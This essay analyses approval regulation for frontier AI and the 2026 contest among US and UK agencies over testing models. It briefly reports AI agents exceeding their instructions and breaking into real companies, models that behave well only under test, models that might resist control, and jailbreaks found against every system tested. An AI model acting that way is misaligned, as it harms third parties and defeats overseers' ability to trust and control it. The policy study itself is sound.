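The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A drug company follows the FDA's testing rules because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also tests more than it would on its own, because the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than the company needs to convince itself. And since much of its future profit depends on drugs the FDA has yet to approve, it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. A law that only requires companies to report their test results creates much weaker incentives.

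Several features of drug regulation make this possible. Each patient in a trial takes the same molecule, so researchers can combine the results. The regulator knows which companies are developing drugs and when they run trials. Liver damage and other common harms are familiar, and trials are often large enough to show how frequently they occur. Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market.

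Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI lacks many of these properties, beginning with a clearly defined product. There is no accepted measure of how dangerous a general-purpose model is. People can also change a model after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software, so it's unclear when it becomes a new product that needs its own approval, or whether evidence about one version applies to another. Even an unreleased model can be dangerous, because someone could steal it and run it, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs or data centers before there is a finished model to test.

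Uncertainty about the possible harms is a more basic problem. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because some of the harms may be ones that nobody has imagined, and a regulator can't require tests for those.

The usual way to test a model is red-teaming, in which testers attack it to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that training may teach a model to behave well in tests but not in use.

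The methods of drug trials don't carry over easily to preventing AI catastrophe. If a harm never appears in 3,000 comparable trials, one can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. That may be good enough for a serious side effect of a useful drug, but it would be far too weak for a catastrophe. A model's behavior in tests also may not be comparable to its behavior in the world.

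A dangerous AI model could harm people who never used it, including people in other countries, whereas a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore expect common international rules to matter far more for AI than for drugs. A country with strict rules gains little protection if developers can move to one with lax rules.

Enforcement would be hard even in a single country. The FDA often can't get companies to finish the studies they promise. Companies made 85 commitments to further study the new drugs it approved in 2008, and five years after approval they had fulfilled only 26. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no similar workforce existed for AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to approval regulation.

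Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation might still work for AI. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data centers or regulators could detect it, and the expense may leave only a few companies to watch. Regulators can also learn over time. The 1906 drug law let the government act against products only after they were on sale. It gained the power to block new drugs decades later, after public disasters and advances in pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell think that registering models, reporting test results and recording accidents could provide similar experience with AI. Countries could try different rules without necessarily racing to have the weakest. Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States, but it moved toward the American standard.

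In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft, Carpenter (2024) suggests that where nobody can estimate probabilities, imagining how things could go wrong may be at least as important as estimation. He also thinks that rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make trying them less risky. He expects much of the future oversight of AI to consist of laboratories and models monitoring one another. UK AISI's recent results make such monitoring less reassuring, since the monitors it tracks are often AI models themselves.

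Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience has a limit. The FDA learned from the sulfanilamide deaths, but a country might not recover from the worst AI disaster. Near misses are safer to learn from. There were few in 2024, but by late 2026 AI agents had gone beyond their instructions in several organizations' tests, including UK AISI's.

Carpenter and Ezell discuss whether a regulator could prevent AI catastrophe, but not whether any agency would want the task. Their analysis does suggest that an agency would more readily accept keeping a register of models or accidents than approving models. An agency that approved models would have to answer for each one without reliable tests of which were safe. An agency that kept a register would promise much less and could learn from the work. The small trials in Carpenter's histories also let agencies learn while promising little.

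### Visible failures and invisible successes

Successful prevention is hard to notice, and AI makes it harder because many countries use the same few frontier models. Frances Kelsey received credit for keeping thalidomide out of the United States because other countries had sold it and seen the harm it caused. If an agency persuades a developer to fix a dangerous flaw in a frontier model, the fix will protect people in every country that uses the model, leaving none to show what would have happened otherwise.

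An agency can still produce results that people notice before any catastrophe. UK AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Anyone can understand such a number, and the institute can repeat the test. But the developers built the safeguards, so the number does not show how much the institute contributed to the improvement. The testers also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

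A visible failure does not always ruin an agency. About three months after UK AISI reported that its agents had acted against real people, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The government had also promised another £500 million for purposes that included testing frontier AI and improving cyber defenses, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute had disclosed the failure itself and could say how it would prevent another. A failure that killed people would be much harder to survive, but even then several agencies and a developer might share the blame.

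### From reluctance to a claim

Even if every premise were true, an agency might still seek the task. If people would blame it for staying out, it may do better to claim the task even if it would probably fail, as the threshold formula shows.

The argument also assumes that an agency must accept or refuse the whole task of preventing AI catastrophe. But an agency could claim responsibility only for the risks from models' hacking ability or their knowledge of weapons. It would have less to lose, and it might already have the skills it needs.

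An agency can claim a task without doing it. The FDA claimed authority over laboratory tests for decades while mostly declining to regulate them. An agency could likewise claim responsibility for a danger from AI and do little to reduce it, so counting only public claims could overstate how much agencies are doing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Predictions that could fail

Carpenter and Ezell don't forecast which agencies will want the task of preventing AI catastrophe, and Maor's model of jurisdictional claims dates from 2010, so the predictions below are all inferences. The first comes from the argument that no agency will volunteer, and the others extend Carpenter's theory of autonomy and Maor's model to frontier AI.

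| Account | What agencies should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Decline the work or try to give it back, leaving the risk without an owner | An agency asks for responsibility for preventing AI catastrophe, or fights to keep it |
| Carpenter's theory | Claim the parts closest to their existing reputations, often after a small trial | Agencies with strong reputations leave the AI problems in their own fields to others, or agencies claim parts far from anything they are known for |
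| Maor's model | Claim authority after an alarming disclosure or a rival's move, even from a position of weakness | Agencies stay silent after such events, or make claims just as often when nothing has happened |

The accounts make different predictions about particular dangers. If an AI model proved very good at hacking, the avoidance account predicts that even agencies with experience in computer security would avoid responsibility for the danger, while Carpenter's theory predicts that they would claim it. For loss of control, both predict that no agency will claim responsibility until one has earned a reputation in a closely related area. Maor's model predicts that an alarming incident could prompt even an agency without such a reputation to claim it.

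A fair test has to exclude tasks that agencies did not choose. If a president orders an agency to test models, its compliance doesn't show whether it wanted the job. An agency's own statements are better evidence, especially if they came before the order or went beyond it. A request for more money is weaker evidence, since the budget-maximizing officials in Niskanen's theory would make one too.

As with core tasks, a researcher would have to decide in advance which parts of preventing AI catastrophe are close to an agency's reputation. Otherwise, any part that an agency successfully claimed could seem to have been close all along.

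Maor's prediction about timing is harder to test in a field where bad news is so frequent. Suppose alarming disclosures about AI arrive at random, one every two months on average. Even if agencies ignored them, about 78 percent of their claims would come within three months of a disclosure. If disclosures arrived only once every two years, the figure would be about 12 percent. Three months might also be too short a window, because the FDA took sixty days to act on human tissue but about eleven months to respond to the NIH's plan for gene therapy. Moves by rival agencies are less frequent, so they offer a better test. A researcher could also compare agencies after the same disclosure, to see whether those most exposed to blame are quicker to claim the task.

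Early evidence from Britain is inconclusive. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* offered to help developers agree on good practice, citing three years of testing and research. It added that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Carpenter's theory would predict the offer, because it stays close to what the institute is known for. The disclaimer looks more like avoidance, but the institute is a research organization inside a government department, so it may have been following ministers' policy.

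The events of late November support Maor's model less than they first appear to. In that model, alarming information threatens an agency's reputation and forces it to respond. Here the institute wrote the warning itself, in a letter that Burnham had asked it to publish. On November 30, the day after the letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards. The institute gained a larger role, which Burnham announced on its behalf.

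## The contest between US agencies over testing frontier AI

In 2026 US agencies disagreed over who should test frontier AI models, mainly for their ability to hack. The dispute is an early test of the predictions about which agencies would want this kind of work.

### CAISI in spring 2026

The main US body for testing frontier models was CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, so it tests models under voluntary agreements.

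By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports more than 40 evaluations by CAISI.

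CAISI did this work with only about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and a third of that was borrowed. Even so, many people thought it had some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

CAISI therefore looked much like Carpenter's successful bureaus in their early stages, since it had skilled staff and had already run a series of small trials. But it had little protection from its superiors. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company.

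### The dispute over who should test

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held it back from general release. Several people told Defense One (2026) that the NSA was testing Mythos by May.

Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (The Washington Post) that the administration was by then sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models. They cited two anonymous people who knew of the plan. Defense One, summarizing the Post's reporting, wrote that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an evaluation center inside the intelligence community. Some people at Commerce argued that CAISI was better suited to the work because of its evaluation system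 and expert staff, according to a version of the Post's article on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

This is fairly good evidence that Commerce wanted to keep the task. It is less clear how hard the intelligence agencies were trying to get it. The Post's headline describes them as competing for influence, and The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials who favored the AI industry. But the White House proposed the new center, and the NSA may simply have been willing to accept what its superiors offered.

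KQ2, a local television station, reported that much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the government's main contact for AI companies. Companies already had agreements with CAISI and respected its expertise. They may also have expected it to be easier on them. The Post wrote that Commerce had been promoting a pro-industry strategy, and that moving the tests to intelligence agencies could bring closer scrutiny of security risks. Support from the companies an agency tests is therefore ambiguous evidence of a good reputation.

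In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, but KQ2 reports that the White House had told CAISI to remove material it had posted that month.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigned

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower order on June 2 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026),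 but the final order set 30.

The order is Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It divides the work as follows.

| Agency | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; jointly designs the model tests and the framework for access |
| NSA | Jointly designs the tests and the framework; its director decides which models they cover |
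| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Jointly designs the tests and the framework; directs the defense of civilian government systems |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Gives advice on the tests and the framework |

The three lead agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives this determination to the NSA's director. The order is slightly unclear about whether that means setting the threshold or applying it to each model, but the NSA has the final say either way. The director must consult CISA, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, a White House official. Commerce is not on that list, and the order does not mention CAISI.

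The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone design a biological virus, or that resisted its developer's control, would not count as a covered frontier model on those grounds.

Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, and if it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. They can also help the government choose those partners. By its express terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

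It also provided no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service, it relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. A budget-maximizing agency would have gained little from these tasks at first, though it might have hoped that Congress would fund them later.

Secrecy may have made the testing more attractive to the NSA than it would be to an agency that works in public. Outsiders would rarely hear of a test, whether it was successful or botched. This could lower the threshold for accepting the task, as narrowing the task did in the earlier numerical example. Secrecy would protect the NSA much less if a model it had tested went on to cause a catastrophe.

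### Testing without publishing

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The Standing identifies one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

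Two people told Transformer that CAISI kept testing models. But in Carpenter's histories, agencies won support for larger programs by publicizing successful trials. CAISI could still impress developers and other officials who saw its results, but it could no longer use new reports to show Congress or the public what it could do.

The administration also restricted some models directly, with the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its new head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had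 little effect on the decision.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a White House official's statement that the three lead agencies' framework for voluntary testing was ready by its August deadline. The framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The White House had not released it by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by mid-October.

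In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This conflicts with the order's wording, but a developer that had watched the government take Anthropic's models offline might not feel free to refuse a test. The administration could thus make a threat similar to the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market. However, Commerce's export officials and the White House controlled that threat, and neither the NSA nor CAISI could use it alone.

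In August, the NSA said it wanted access to all models, although the order offers it access only to those above the hacking threshold. In December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's summary of the story. The agency reportedly also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

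### Who is responsible for loss of control?

The order of September 29, 2026 is mainly about vocabulary, although its title, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, might suggest that it puts an agency in charge of the most extreme risks. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order tells every federal agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which keeps the same legal definition for now. Kratsios, an adviser to the president, received 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, a task that does not include deciding who should keep the technology under control.

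On the same day, Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord that does deal with control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should oversee all of it. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

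Government agencies have some responsibility for controlling the AI systems they use. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national security memorandum of June 5 requires the AI that military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum explains that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting its obligations. The memorandum would cover an NSA system that stopped obeying its operators, but it would not obviously cover a model that escaped from a private developer before the government had bought it.

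CAISI comes closest to having the wider task. It employs alignment specialists, and its many responsibilities include, at least in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. But Congress has not written those responsibilities into law, and CAISI can't make a developer fix a model.

Responsibility for the risk of losing control of privately developed AI is therefore fragmented, and no agency in the public record both accepts that responsibility and has the power to reduce the risk. The June order doesn't assign the risk to any agency, and the September accord leaves most of the work to companies. The unpublished framework could assign more than the order required, and an agency may be working on the problem in secret.

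### The White House as the deciding force

A simpler explanation for all of this than reputation may be that the White House decided who would test AI and what they could publish. In this explanation, as in Kernell's account of rural mail delivery, agencies mostly carry out the decisions of elected politicians.

Three decisions strongly suggest that CAISI did not have enough support to make politicians defer to it. The White House removed Burns as CAISI's director before Burns had time to build or damage a reputation there. Trump postponed the broader order after the reported calls from Sacks and technology executives. Administration officials then stopped CAISI's reports, although its testing agreements remained useful to the government.

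The export controls are even harder to explain by an agency's wishes. The Commerce Department formally imposed them, but Transformer attributes them to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence than they did, even though his department held the legal power. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

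The Treasury's leading role fits this explanation too. The department helps protect banks from hackers but was not well known for judging AI models. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, did have influence with the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and that his conflict with Bessent worsened after a dispute over Anthropic.

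However, White House officials did not all agree. The explanation that the White House decided also doesn't show why it gave the hacking tests to the NSA rather than to another loyal agency. The NSA's reputation for skill at hacking is an obvious reason. If that is why officials chose it, reputation affected the outcome through what politicians believed, without giving the NSA autonomy in Carpenter's sense. Nor does the explanation show why Commerce officials resisted a White House proposal, since an agency that only carried out the White House's wishes would have gone along with it.

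### How the predictions did

The avoidance account poorly explains how agencies responded to testing AI for hacking. Commerce officials fought to keep CAISI's role in testing, and the NSA asked for more access than the order gave it. Neither tried to avoid the task the way Strategic Command did with collision warnings.

This doesn't refute the account entirely, because promising to test a model is a much smaller commitment than promising to prevent a catastrophe. If a model passes CAISI's tests and later does great harm, CAISI can reply that it had no power to stop the release. Avoidance could also still explain why no agency is clearly responsible for loss of control. But Carpenter's theory predicts the same gap, and an administration that wants companies to police themselves might leave it unfilled even if an agency volunteered.

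Carpenter's theory did better at predicting which tasks agencies would want. CAISI's supporters cited its testing experience, and the NSA sought more influence over models that could hack. The NSA's reported request about cryptography fits best, because the agency exists to make and break codes. A researcher could have identified these as core tasks long before Mythos, so the match doesn't depend on deciding afterward which tasks were close to an agency's reputation. The Treasury is the main exception. Protecting banks gives it some connection with computer security, but that hardly explains a leading role in testing frontier models.

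The theory was worse at predicting which agency would win. CAISI had skilled staff, completed trials and supporters in both industry and Congress, yet it lost influence. Defenders of the theory could reply that CAISI's coalition was too narrow, or that the NSA offered politicians an alternative, which made CAISI less distinctive. Both replies are plausible but easy to make once the result is known. Testing them would require specifying in advance how broad a coalition an agency needs and how close a substitute must be to weaken its position.

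Both of Maor's triggers, alarming information and a rival's move, appear in this case. The argument over testing broke out within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos, but alarming news about AI is so common that the timing is weak evidence for the first trigger. Commerce's resistance to the proposed intelligence center is more informative because it responded to a particular rival. But Commerce was defending work it already did, and Maor's model is about agencies that claim authority over something new.

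The export controls look more like a jurisdictional claim, because Commerce applied an existing legal power to a new kind of product after learning that it was dangerous. But if Transformer's account is right, the department was not acting mainly to protect its own reputation. The NSA seems to have made its request about cryptography on its own, soon after receiving alarming information, as Maor would expect, but it asked for cooperation and did not publicly claim any legal authority. It also had a direct interest in the research, because new attacks could expose the secrets it protects or alert other countries to methods it wanted to use.

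The break-ins by AI agents in July were a better test of whether a threat to an agency's reputation leads it to claim jurisdiction over loss of control, because they were public and involved systems acting in ways their developers had not intended. The most visible federal response on loss of control was the September accord, which relied on the companies. This counts somewhat against Maor's model, unless the agencies concerned thought nobody would blame them or the White House kept them from speaking.

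If the prediction was that no agency would want any part of the task, Commerce's resistance refutes it. But one case can't show how often agencies behave this way, and it reveals little about causes when several explanations predict the same event. Suppose the NSA had a 70 percent chance of ending up as the judge of models' hacking ability under Carpenter's theory, and a 60 percent chance under the White House explanation. After seeing that outcome, someone who began evenly divided between the two should give Carpenter's theory only a 54 percent chance of being right.

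The agencies' bids are also harder to observe than the president's orders. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, who may exaggerate their own side's expertise or the other side's ambition. Agencies that quietly decided to stay out would have left little evidence. The case may therefore make agencies look more eager for the work than they were.

### The British comparison

UK AISI helps separate some of these explanations because it does similar work to CAISI and also lacks direct regulatory power. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It also appears to have more influence over its government. It contributes to regulators' work and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends Britain against hackers.

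A testing body can thus gain influence without the power to block a model. But the comparison doesn't show that UK AISI gained its influence through a better reputation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Such connections could give an institute influence even if few people outside government had heard of it. They may also have helped UK AISI avoid a contest like the one CAISI faced, since GCHQ had less reason to see it as an outsider.

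Developers' reports suggest that UK AISI has found more vulnerabilities than CAISI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable list several that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. UK AISI's greater funding and staff would help explain this. But developers choose what to include in such reports, and CAISI may have shared findings with them privately, so its absence is weak evidence that it found nothing.

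British ministers may also have found it easier to support a strong tester because the developers it tests most prominently are American. A harsh report from CAISI could hurt companies that the US administration wants to promote. The two governments' different interests could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between the institutes' reputations.

More money for CAISI would make the comparison fairer. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, still about a quarter of UK AISI's. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST, and have it license the organizations that audit AI developers. If CAISI received that money and those powers but the White House kept ignoring its findings, a lack of resources could no longer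 explain its weakness.
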